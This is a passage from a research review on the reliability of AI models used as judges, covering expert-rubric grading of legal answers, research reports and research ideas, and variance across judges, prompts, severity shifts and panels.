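The criteria given to AI judges vary more across studies in law and science than in medicine, which helps test how much the criteria matter. In most legal studies, the judge uses a detailed list of criteria that lawyers wrote for the specific question. In studies of research ideas, the judge scores a few broad qualities or just chooses between two proposals.

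### Legal answers graded with expert rubrics

Akyürek and colleagues tested three judges on 101 *PRBench* tasks from law and finance. For each task, the judges and two experts graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, marking every criterion in the task's rubric as present or absent.

| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
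| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Expert, against the other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other when measured by kappa, but slightly less when measured by macro F1. The experts' two figures can't both describe the same set of verdicts, because under the conversion applied to HealthBench, a macro F1 of 0.813 implies a kappa of 0.626, or more if the two experts answered "met" at different rates. That would put the experts ahead of every judge. The judges' figures fit the conversion, so the mismatch probably comes from a mistake in the experts' row or from pooling the experts' verdicts differently for the two measures. Whichever figure is right, the gap between the best judges and a second expert is small. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the benchmark's judge because it was cheaper than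 GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts as well.

Law could still be harder or easier to judge than these figures suggest, because they pool it with finance.

The way the experts wrote the criteria probably helped. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a true-or-false answer, and contain everything a grader needs to know. For example, a grader can know nothing about bank liquidity and still check one finance criterion, worth 7 points, that lists six ways for a bank to manage the timing of its payments and requires the answer to mention at least two.

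*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement in Chinese law. Its benchmark has 649 questions, some from real requests for legal advice and some in the style of a judicial examination. Lawyers and doctoral students who had passed China's legal qualification exam wrote 12,337 grading criteria. Three legal experts graded six AI systems' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge, a small open model called Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with each expert on 79% of the criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the judge couldn't have done this well just by favouring the more common verdict. The paper gives no kappa for agreement among the experts, so the judge's kappa can't be compared with a human one.

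In one question, three creditors have claims on the same car. A repairer is holding it because of an unpaid bill, a lender has a registered mortgage on it, and a second lender later took it as a pledge. The most heavily weighted criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to rank the repairer first, the mortgage lender second and the pledge holder third. Two others award 8 points each for explaining parts of that order. A judge needs only careful reading to check whether an answer gives this order, although working it out takes some knowledge of Chinese property law.

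Judging by the study's costs, an AI judge replaces little of the experts' work, because writing the reference answers and rubrics cost far more than grading would. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, of which they kept 649. Having three experts grade the six answers to each of 50 questions cost about $221. At that rate, one expert could have graded all 18 systems in the benchmark on every question for about $3,000. The savings from an AI judge do add up over time, since each new system also has to be graded.

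The judge also ranked the six systems much as the experts did. On average, the judge and an expert put 90% of the 15 possible pairs in the same order, so they differed on one or two. That is unsurprising, because two of the systems, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, scored only 0.09 percentage points apart on the full benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the grading with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 as judges. Each ranked the 18 systems as Qwen3.6-27B had, except for one or two of the 153 pairs. Some of this agreement is due to the systems' wide range of scores, from 6% to 75%, which made most pairs easy to tell apart. The benchmark's construction also made the systems easier to tell apart, since Chen and colleagues had tried each question on three Qwen3 models of different sizes, revised rubrics that failed to separate those models, and dropped questions where revision didn't help.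 The judges agreed with one another more than Qwen3.6-27B agreed with the experts. This could be because the judges have shared preferences, or because the scores of the 18 systems were more spread out than those of the six the experts graded.

In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much less even results, although their judges also used rubrics written by legal experts. Their benchmark covers three kinds of Chinese legal work. Three legal experts graded answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each legal field, and Shi and colleagues correlated the experts' scores with those of three AI judges.

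| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting documents | Client consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.1 had slightly the highest correlation on case analysis but by far the lowest on consultation, where Gemini 3.0 Pro did well with the same rubrics. In the consultation tasks, a client tells a muddled story and leaves out important facts, and the criteria list the facts a good lawyer would ask about. Judges may differ over whether a vague follow-up question counts as asking about a particular fact. The sample may also have been tiny, since the benchmark has only 60 consultation and 40 drafting questions, and a tenth of those is six and four.

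Shi and colleagues also give an example of grading without the rubric. A couple had divorced on paper but went on living together, and the dispute was over who owned some lottery winnings. One AI answer scored 76.5 out of 80 without the rubric and 49 with it. With the rubric, the answer got full marks for its conclusion, but only 5 of the 20 points for statutes and 10 of the 20 for the facts. The grader without the rubric evidently didn't notice that statutes were missing. The researchers picked this single example to make their point, and a lawyer who cared mainly about the conclusion might prefer the higher score.

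### Passages from human rights cases

Agreement was much lower in a study that gave judges no list of what to look for. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, examined whether a model that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights relies on sensible parts of the case. Two programs picked out the passages behind the model's predictions in ten cases, and a legal expert picked out passages independently. A second expert read only these passages and decided whether they supported a finding that the state had violated someone's rights, and whether they were enough to justify one. Three open models answered both questions about the same 30 sets of passages.

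Kappa between the models and the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Llama 3.1 had the highest kappa, on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), and most of the other intervals included zero. Showing Llama the expert's verdicts on similar cases lowered its kappa to 0.30. The models often disagreed with one another about the same document.

Some of these judgments should have been easy. The programs often produced fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5", and the expert rejected most of their selections on both questions. So the low kappas may reflect the limits of the models, which were already old in 2026, more than the difficulty of legal judgment.

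It is also unclear how well another lawyer would have done, because the standard came from one person. The four legal experts who wrote the guidelines for the second expert worked through 12 trial decisions and discussed their disagreements before settling on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. That suggests lawyers don't automatically agree about this either.

### Research reports and scientific tasks

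*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on long research reports. Research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each answered 101 questions, and nine annotators graded the 303 reports on criteria that people had written for each question. This is only partly a test of scientific judgment, because eight of the questions are about science and engineering and 17 are about AI, while others cover topics such as history and shopping. The "experts" had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in each subject.

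The judges' macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also mark a criterion "partially satisfied". Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

The 20-point drop makes the problem look worse than it is, because random guessing scores 0.50 with two possible verdicts but only 0.33 with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on Google's reports fell from 0.76 with two verdicts to 0.57 with three. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, it fell from 0.52 to 0.35. That drop is still large because two graders who agree that a report falls short of a criterion can easily disagree about whether it deserves half the points.

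Sharma and colleagues put the judges at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement. That would mean a human macro F1 of nearly 0.9, and a much larger gap between judges and people than in *PRBench*. Part of the gap may come from the length of the reports. Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words, so a judge could overlook a relevant sentence or give credit for a passing mention. After adjusting for how common each type of criterion was, Sharma and colleagues found that judges and annotators disagreed slightly more often about citations and how well a report combined its sources than about other criteria.

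Sharma and colleagues also varied the wording of the criteria. Adding short examples of what would count raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that automated expansion can't replace expert curation. But the drop was probably this large because the judge and the annotators were no longer answering the same question, assuming the annotators' verdicts were on the original criteria. If the model added a condition to a criterion, for example, the correct verdict could change from "met" to "not met". The experiment is a good reason not to let a model revise an expert's rubric unsupervised, but it doesn't show how well a model would write one from scratch.

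Two other benchmarks are closer to scientific work. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, using rubrics that the papers' authors helped write to grade the attempts. OpenAI compared AI judges' grades with human grades on a small set of attempts, and a judge built on o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83. The comparison treats the human grades as correct, so we can't tell from it whether a second person would have matched them better than the AI judge did.

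ProfBench, which Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2025, has 80 tasks and 2,448 criteria. Its tasks include doctoral-level physics and chemistry, as well as finance and consulting. Besides macro F1, it measures whether a judge favours some AI systems over others, such as those from its own developer. In an invented example, experts find that system A meets 60% of the criteria and system B meets 50%, while a judge from A's developer reports 68% and 52%. The judge overrates A by 8 points and B by 2, a bias of 6 points. Overrating both systems equally would not affect their ranking. The measure is useful because a judge can agree with experts on most criteria and still skew a close comparison in favour of its developer's systems.

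### Research ideas

Research ideas are harder to grade than reports or legal answers because nobody can list in advance what a good new idea should contain. Two studies from 2026 tested general-purpose judges on grading research ideas and got nearly opposite results.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, built a system that proposes ideas for AI research and needed an AI judge to evaluate it. To check how well such judges agree with experts, they had three experts score 72 AI-written ideas on a generic rubric of six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, at 0.43.

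Whether GPT-6 Astra really matched an expert depends on how Liu and colleagues combined the human scores. If they correlated the judge with each expert separately, the two figures are comparable. If they used the average of the three experts, the comparison favours the judge, because averaging removes some of the experts' individual noise. A fourth expert who agreed with the others as well as they agreed among themselves would correlate with that average at

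$$\frac{0.57}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.57)/3}} \approx 0.67$$

and GPT-6 Astra would fall somewhat short. All 72 ideas also came from systems running on GPT-6 Astra, so the test can't show whether the judge would prefer its own ideas to another model's.

Soundness, meaning whether the argument for the idea holds together, was the hardest quality for the experts and for every judge to agree on, and the only one on which GPT-6 Astra did worse than the experts. This may be partly because a judge's soundness score depends on presentation. Liu and colleagues summarised ideas briefly, then had AI agents expand them into detailed research plans without changing the core idea. For their best-performing system, the average soundness score from two AI judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the score for importance fell. The increase isn't necessarily a mistake, because more detail can give a judge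 better grounds for confidence. But a weak idea might gain as much from a thorough write-up as a strong one.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models were much worse than people at choosing between proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree on 77%.

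The human figure of 77% is high partly because of the test's design. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and only preferences they called "strong" went into the benchmark. So 77% probably overstates how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. But removing the doubtful cases should have made the test easier for the models too.

Fable 5's score of 60% on only 92 pairs is weak evidence that it has any skill at the task. Random guessing would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, so the model may be barely better than chance, but it probably falls short of the 77% estimated for researchers.

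A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and had no web search. Baig and colleagues want models that can help automate safety research, and such a model would presumably have more time and be able to look things up. The result therefore applies to quick judgments, and a more careful setup might narrow or widen the gap.

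To compare the two studies, it helps to turn the correlations from *InsightPro* into choices between pairs. If two graders' scores are roughly normally distributed with correlation $r$, the chance that they put two random ideas in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is 70% for GPT-6 Astra with an expert and 69% for two experts. So the judge did considerably better than the models in *TASTE*, and the experts agreed less than the safety researchers did.

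It isn't clear why. The six qualities may have helped by telling the judge what to look for, whereas a safety researcher's preference can rest on unstated views about which problems matter. The judges in *InsightPro* also had related papers to consult for some of the qualities. The ideas they judged came from six different AI systems, so some differences in quality may have been easy to see.

### Checking for stated content as an explanation

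One explanation for these results is that agreement is high when the judge only has to check for content listed in a rubric, and lower when it has to set the standard itself. The table puts most of the studies on roughly the same scale and includes two medical benchmarks for comparison. Figures marked with an asterisk are approximate conversions from other measures.

| Study | What the judge had to go on | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
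|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medicine | Broad criteria shared by many conversations | 0.42* | 0.34* |
| PanCanBench, medicine | Criteria for the question | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | Criteria for the question | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Chen and colleagues, Chinese law | Criteria for the question | 0.59 | |
| Sharma and colleagues, research reports | Criteria for the question | 0.43 to 0.52* | |
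| Liu and colleagues, research ideas | Six broad qualities | 0.40* | 0.39* |
| Namazov and colleagues, human rights cases | Two general questions | −0.23 to 0.40 | |
| Baig and colleagues, research proposals | A choice between two proposals | 0.20* | 0.54* |

The overall order fits the explanation fairly well. HealthBench and PRBench are especially useful to compare because GPT-4.1 was a judge in both. Its kappa was much higher with PRBench's specific criteria than with HealthBench's broad ones, and the gap in human agreement was even larger. PanCanBench's criteria are medical but specific to each question, and its kappas are closer to those in PRBench, which suggests that the difference isn't just between medicine and law. Still, the studies differ in their answers, experts and judges as well as their criteria. Studies of legal issue trees and Greek bar examination answers are closer to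 a controlled test because they vary the criteria for the same answers.

A rubric is not enough if the AI judge interprets it differently from the experts. GPT-5.1 had a detailed expert rubric for the consultation tasks in *PLAWBENCH*, but its scores correlated with the lawyers' at only 0.47. The judges in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* also had specific criteria, but they agreed with people less than the judges in *PRBench* did. A criterion such as "combines the evidence from several studies" may be specific to a question but still leave most of the judging to the grader.

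*InsightPro* is a different kind of exception. Agreement between the judge and the experts was fairly low, as the explanation predicts for a generic rubric, but the experts agreed with one another just as little. The usual test is whether a judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. The judge passed it without a domain rubric, partly because the experts had no common standard.

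The experts in *TASTE* had no written criteria, yet after discussion they agreed with one another almost as well as the experts in *PRBench* did with a rubric. The models had no access to whatever standard the experts shared, and did little better than chance. If that pattern holds in other fields, domain rubrics will be most needed where experts largely agree about what is good but haven't written it down.

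## How scores vary across AI judges, tasks and prompts

Agreement studies usually compare AI judges with experts one judge at a time, so they are weak evidence of how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Measuring that requires a crossed study, in which several judges grade the same material. No one seems to have published a crossed study that reports how much of the variance in scores comes from each source for AI answers in medicine, law or science. The available evidence comes from general chat, school essays, a language exam, safety tests and interviews about depression.

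### Variance shares in the crossed studies

For *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand collected about 350,000 judgments from nine AI judges to test how well they can tell AI systems apart. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) preregistered hypotheses, then had 12 judges score 2,377 school essays three times each. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges decide whether 141 AI answers to hazardous prompts were safe.

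In the other two studies, AI judges graded people. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven AI raters with two human raters on stories and emails by 30 students of Chinese. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) used 11 open models to rate 189 interviews for symptoms of depression.

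| Study | Object of measurement | Object | Judge severity | Object × judge | Largest other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand, MT-Bench questions | AI system | 4.5% | not given | 3%* | System × question 29%*, three-way interaction 27%* |
| Sunkavalli, Brazilian essays | Essay | 57% | 17% | 14% | Repeat runs 8% |
| Messing, safety tests | Single answer | 22% | under 1%* | 44% | Residual 28% |
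| Song and colleagues, stories, AI raters | Student | 34%* | 4%* | 9%* | Residual 30%*, student × task 13%* |
| Song and colleagues, emails, AI raters | Student | 25%* | 0%* | 2%* | Student × task 31%*, residual 29%* |
| Lin, depression interviews | Patient | 10.5% | 30% | 8% | Judge × answer format 16% |

Asterisks mark shares calculated from other figures in the study. Shares from different rows are hard to compare, because each depends on how varied the objects were and on which conditions the researcher varied. Messing's 44% is disagreement about single answers, much of which would average out in a system's overall score. Anand's 3% is disagreement about whole systems, so averaging over more questions wouldn't reduce it. That 3% is large relative to the 4.5% of variance that comes from differences between systems, and it limits a single judge's reliability to at most 4.5/(4.5 + 3) = 0.60.

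AI systems also show case specificity, in that their relative performance varies from question to question. In the California science assessment, the person-by-task variance was 1.7 times the variance between students. On MT-Bench, the system-by-question variance was more than six times the variance between systems. A ranking based on a few questions would therefore be very unreliable even with a perfect judge.

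### Ceilings for rankings of AI systems

Anand gave all nine judges the same generic instruction, to score each answer from 0 to 5. Six were current models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three were an older model of the kind used in earlier papers, a deliberately weak model, and a second copy of one of the six, reached through a different provider. Three of the four question sets came from public benchmarks. Anand made the fourth by keeping only questions on which systems' scores had differed widely in a pilot.

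| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80, nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.80, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three runs. The six-judge figures are the better guide to current practice, since nobody would knowingly choose a weak judge. They are fairly reassuring because one judge with enough questions can exceed 0.80, a conventional threshold, on three of the four sets and just misses it on MT-Bench, at 0.798. But all six judges come from two companies, and judges from other developers might disagree more.

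The ceilings also depend on which systems are compared. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompts each, and on MT-Bench the prompts accounted for 56% of the variance between systems. Comparing the 14 models instead of the 42 systems lowers the nine-judge ceiling from 0.60 to 0.40. Close competitors are even harder to separate. One judge would put two neighbours in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges barely helps.

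However, part of the system-by-judge component comes from differences in how widely judges spread their scores, which don't affect ranking. Suppose one judge gives three systems 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The judges agree on the order, but the first spreads its scores twice as widely, and the analysis counts this as an interaction between systems and judges. The ceilings may therefore understate how well one judge reproduces another's ranking.

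With one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, two systems have to differ by 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale before an evaluator can be 95% confident that the difference is real. Using all 80 questions lowers this threshold only to 0.54. Anand found 17 improvements on MT-Bench in published papers, all below 0.54, with a median of 0.17. The threshold is probably too high for these papers, because the formula treats the two systems as unrelated, but researchers often compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that favours one version's style will probably favour the other's too, so some of the error cancels.

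Anand also calculated that the best use of 120 gradings per system on MT-Bench is to have four judges each grade the same 30 questions once. By the same formula, this design can detect a gap of about 0.39 points, compared with 0.52 for one judge grading 120 questions.

### Reference answers, scales and pairwise choices

Changing the judging method can help as much as adding judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1–10 scale, and its GPT-4-written reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. With the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3.

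Most of the gain came from larger differences between systems rather than from smaller errors. On a common scale, the smallest detectable gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points, so the error variance shrank by about 16%, while the variance between systems roughly doubled. A likely reason is that a judge with the correct solution in its prompt marks down wrong answers it would otherwise accept, as GPT-4 did in the early experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A domain rubric could have the same effect on medical or legal answers. But Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the references together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

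Itemised criteria don't always help. In the pilot for the selected questions, Anand replaced the 0–5 score with a checklist, which separated systems about four times worse. This is weak evidence against expert rubrics, because the pilot used only five systems, one judge and general questions.

Pairwise judging raised the ceiling further, to 0.986 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.00). Four judges compared 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, in both orders. The ceiling stayed above 0.95 when Anand left out the oldest systems. Pairwise judging may have raised it partly because a choice between two answers doesn't depend on how widely a judge spreads its scores.

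The order in which a judge sees the answers can cause errors. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and one system won 25 points more often. The median win-rate improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points, so a researcher who always put the new system first could report an improvement of that size even if the new system was no better.

Messing got an apparently opposite result on political slant. Three judges rated how conservative AI answers were on a scale of 1 to 5, and in a second version of the task they chose between two answers. Differences between judges, including disagreements over particular items, accounted for 14.5% of the variance in the ratings and about half the variance in the choices.

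The two studies count different things. Messing's judges varied in how often they picked the answer labelled A, from 5–15% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55–71% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Messing's analysis counts such differences as disagreement between judges, while Anand removed most of their effect by averaging each system's results over both answer orders. Messing also measured single items, so the analysis fully counts disagreements that would average out over a whole benchmark.

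### Severity, model versions and anchor essays

A judge's severity matters when answers have to meet a fixed standard. In Sunkavalli's main test, 12 judges used a 0-to-1,000 scale to score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them. Yet all 12 judges correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation alone could shift the average score by as much as 219 points.

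The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one score per essay and no information about the rater. This limits conclusions about which judge scores at the right level. It doesn't affect the 219-point spread between judges, because a different human standard would shift every judge's offset by the same amount.

On English essays that two trained people had also marked, the highest and lowest average scores among 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the two people. A wider range is expected from 11 judges than from two, but the standard deviation of the AI judges' severity was also 8 to 15 times that implied by the two people's scores.

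An AI judge's severity can change when its developer updates the model. All five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which had scored them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points. A benchmark that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would show a large drop in scores even if the answers hadn't changed. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 before finishing the study.

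Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected that these shifts would not show up in the usual agreement statistics. Rescoring a fixed set of essays is still more informative, because it gives the size and direction of the shift. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

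Essays that people have already scored, called anchors, can also correct a judge's severity. The evaluator calculates the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores on these essays, then subtracts it from the judge's other scores. Without this correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square) averaged 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10.

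A single offset can't remove the remaining disagreement about particular essays. Sunkavalli tested a pass mark of 600 with Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Before the correction, 56% of all essays passed by the human standard but failed by Nova Lite's. Correcting with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

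A judge with a large offset can still be a good choice if the offset can be removed. Squared error is the squared average offset plus the squared error that remains after subtracting that offset. Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and an offset of 189, so about 153 points would remain, the least of any judge. Llama 3.3 70B had an offset of only 30 and would have about 180 points left, the most of any judge. Using anchors to remove the offset would therefore make Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the 12 judges, the most accurate, although most of the others would be only slightly behind.

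Lin found the same pattern in medical material, although the models rated patients rather than AI answers. Lin compared the models' scores with the patients' results on a standard depression questionnaire. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were equally good at ranking patients who screened positive on the questionnaire above those who didn't. But among 100 similar people, 30 of whom would screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

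Using 40 labelled patients to reset each model's threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. It also reduced how often two raters (each a combination of model, prompt and scoring method) gave the same patient opposite results, from 40% to 20%. After the reset, the raters flagged roughly the same number of patients but still chose different people.

A judge's severity very probably affects the scores of medical AI answers too, even with a detailed rubric. In Ye and colleagues' HealthBench test, changing the judge nearly doubled one model's score.

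### Disagreement over particular answers

In Messing's safety test, the judges agreed with one another about most answers, and about 94% of all verdicts were "safe". The large answer-by-judge component comes from a few borderline cases, such as an answer that refuses a dangerous request but perhaps not adequately, because a few disputed answers can account for much of the variance when nearly all verdicts are the same. The component's share of the variance depends on the statistical model. It is 44% if the analysis treats the verdicts as ordinary numbers and 87% if it uses a logistic model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

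Using better judges didn't remove the disagreement. In a separate analysis, the disagreement component was 24% for the original three judges, which included a smaller model, and 61% for three leading models from different companies. Three judges are too few to show that stronger models generally disagree more, but the result is evidence against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from weak judges.

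Scoring more answers improves an estimate of the overall safety rate. Messing projects that doubling the number of answers would cut the error variance by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance. Someone who needs a verdict on a single answer can't average over others, so the verdict may depend on the choice of judge.

Disagreement between judges can also show where to use human reviewers. Messing had three judges classify 50 AI answers about political institutions, using 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of nine people. The judges always matched the human majority on the third of the answers where their verdicts varied least, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. A medical evaluator could likewise send the most disputed answers to physicians, though this would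 miss any error that all the judges made.

Song and colleagues found that AI raters scored students' stories and emails less reliably than human raters did. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for the AI raters and 0.81 for the humans. The gap came mainly from residual variance, which was about 30% of the total for AI raters and 10% or less for humans. The AI raters didn't differ much more than the humans in which students they favoured overall. With unlimited tasks, a single AI rater's coefficient would approach 0.79 for stories and 0.94 for emails, about the same as the humans' 0.83 and 0.90.

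Adding tasks shrinks the residual, so in this exam it would help the AI raters more than one might expect from the single-judge ceiling. The estimates are rough because there were only 30 students. The AI raters were also models that are now old, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Reworded prompts and repeat runs

The effect of changing a prompt depends on what is changed. In Messing's safety test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning contributed less than 5% of the variance. This is probably an underestimate, because a language model wrote the variants, which may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers. In Sunkavalli's study, rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order of the judges by severity (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56).

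Format changes that seem trivial can have large effects. Some of Lin's prompts labeled the answers with letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of flagged patients by a median of 21 percentage points. Telling the models to count only symptoms that the patient had explicitly reported lowered the share by a median of 27 points, but this instruction also changed the standard for what counts as a symptom.

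Estimates of how much a judge's scores change when it repeats a task vary widely. Repeat runs accounted for 8% of the variance in Sunkavalli's study. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times and attributes 45% of the variance to random variation within questions. That figure probably includes some differences between the two models, because their single scores had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77, which imply that error made up only 42% and 23% of the variance.

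The temperature setting explains much of the variation between runs. Setting it to zero removed 38% to 100% of that variation for Sunkavalli's 11 remaining judges, but moved their average severity by no more than 9 points in 1,000. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a judge almost perfectly repeatable while leaving it about as harsh as before. Technical faults can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. When Anand first repeated the gradings, 99.8% of the repeat requests returned a stored copy of the earlier response.

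### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the system-by-judge component about as much as theory predicts. Anand formed small panels from the nine judges and found that the remaining disagreement between panels was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted amount. Adding the same model from a second provider gives a panel almost no extra diversity, since the two copies differed only 1% to 5% as much as distinct models did. In a separate test of five open models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a panel drawn from a single developer is less diverse than its size suggests.

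A panel of AI judges may score reliably and still disagree with experts. Anand compared reliability with accuracy on SummEval, an older collection of news summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The panel recovered the experts' top three systems 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

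On the same summaries, AI judges differed from one another less than the experts did. The system-by-rater variance was 7% to 13% of the system variance for AI judges and 34% for experts, which implies ceilings of about 0.9 for a single AI judge and 0.75 for a single expert. The AI judges may measure quality more consistently, or they may share preferences that the experts don't have. Shared preferences would explain why the larger panel gained so little in accuracy.

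Including people in a panel can make its scores more reliable. Song and colleagues calculated that one human and two AI raters would be more reliable than three AI raters. For emails, though, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI rater lowered reliability. The plain average then gave the less consistent AI raters two-thirds of the weight. A weighted average could give them less.

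### Which findings apply to medicine, law and science

Conclusions that follow from arithmetic, such as the existence of a single-judge ceiling, hold in any field. We can only assume that the sizes of the effects also hold in medicine, law and science. These include the ceilings of 0.60 to 0.93, the number of judges needed, the high ceiling for pairwise choices and the small effect of rewording. Judges might disagree more on specialist answers than on general chat if they differ in what they know about, say, drug interactions, or less if they all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

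A domain rubric might raise the ceiling by reducing the influence of each judge's own preferences. The best evidence comes from Chinese law, where Chen and colleagues tried four judges with expert rubrics and found that they ranked the systems almost identically. But most of those systems were easy to tell apart, and the ceiling can't be calculated because the variance components aren't available.

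The finding that 30 to 100 anchors are enough also comes from essays. For a specialist benchmark, physicians or lawyers would have to grade the anchors, and if only one person graded them, the corrected scores would reflect that person's severity. Sunkavalli found that a judge's severity could change from one set of essays to another, and even between two rubrics for the same essays. A correction for questions about medication might therefore be wrong for questions about emergencies.

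The closest thing to a crossed study of specialist answers is *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine AI replies. Four AI judges and three human experts with psychiatric training rated the replies on seven qualities. The AI judges gave higher scores than the experts. Reliability was strong for guidance and informativeness, weaker for empathy, and doubtful for relevance and safety.

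Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all the conversations before calculating reliability. Averaging over so many conversations removes almost all the error that more questions could, so their consistency measure is close to the single-judge ceiling. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on about nine systems, with 95% intervals up to 0.79 wide on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The averaging also hides how much the ranking of systems changes from one conversation to the next. Badawi and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers may be able to estimate the missing components without collecting new ratings.

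## Experiments that remove or replace the domain rubric

The most direct way to test what a rubric contributes is to change only the criteria while keeping the judge and the answers the same. Few such experiments cover medicine, law or science, and some of them omit the most useful comparison, an expert-written rubric.

### Planted errors in medical answers

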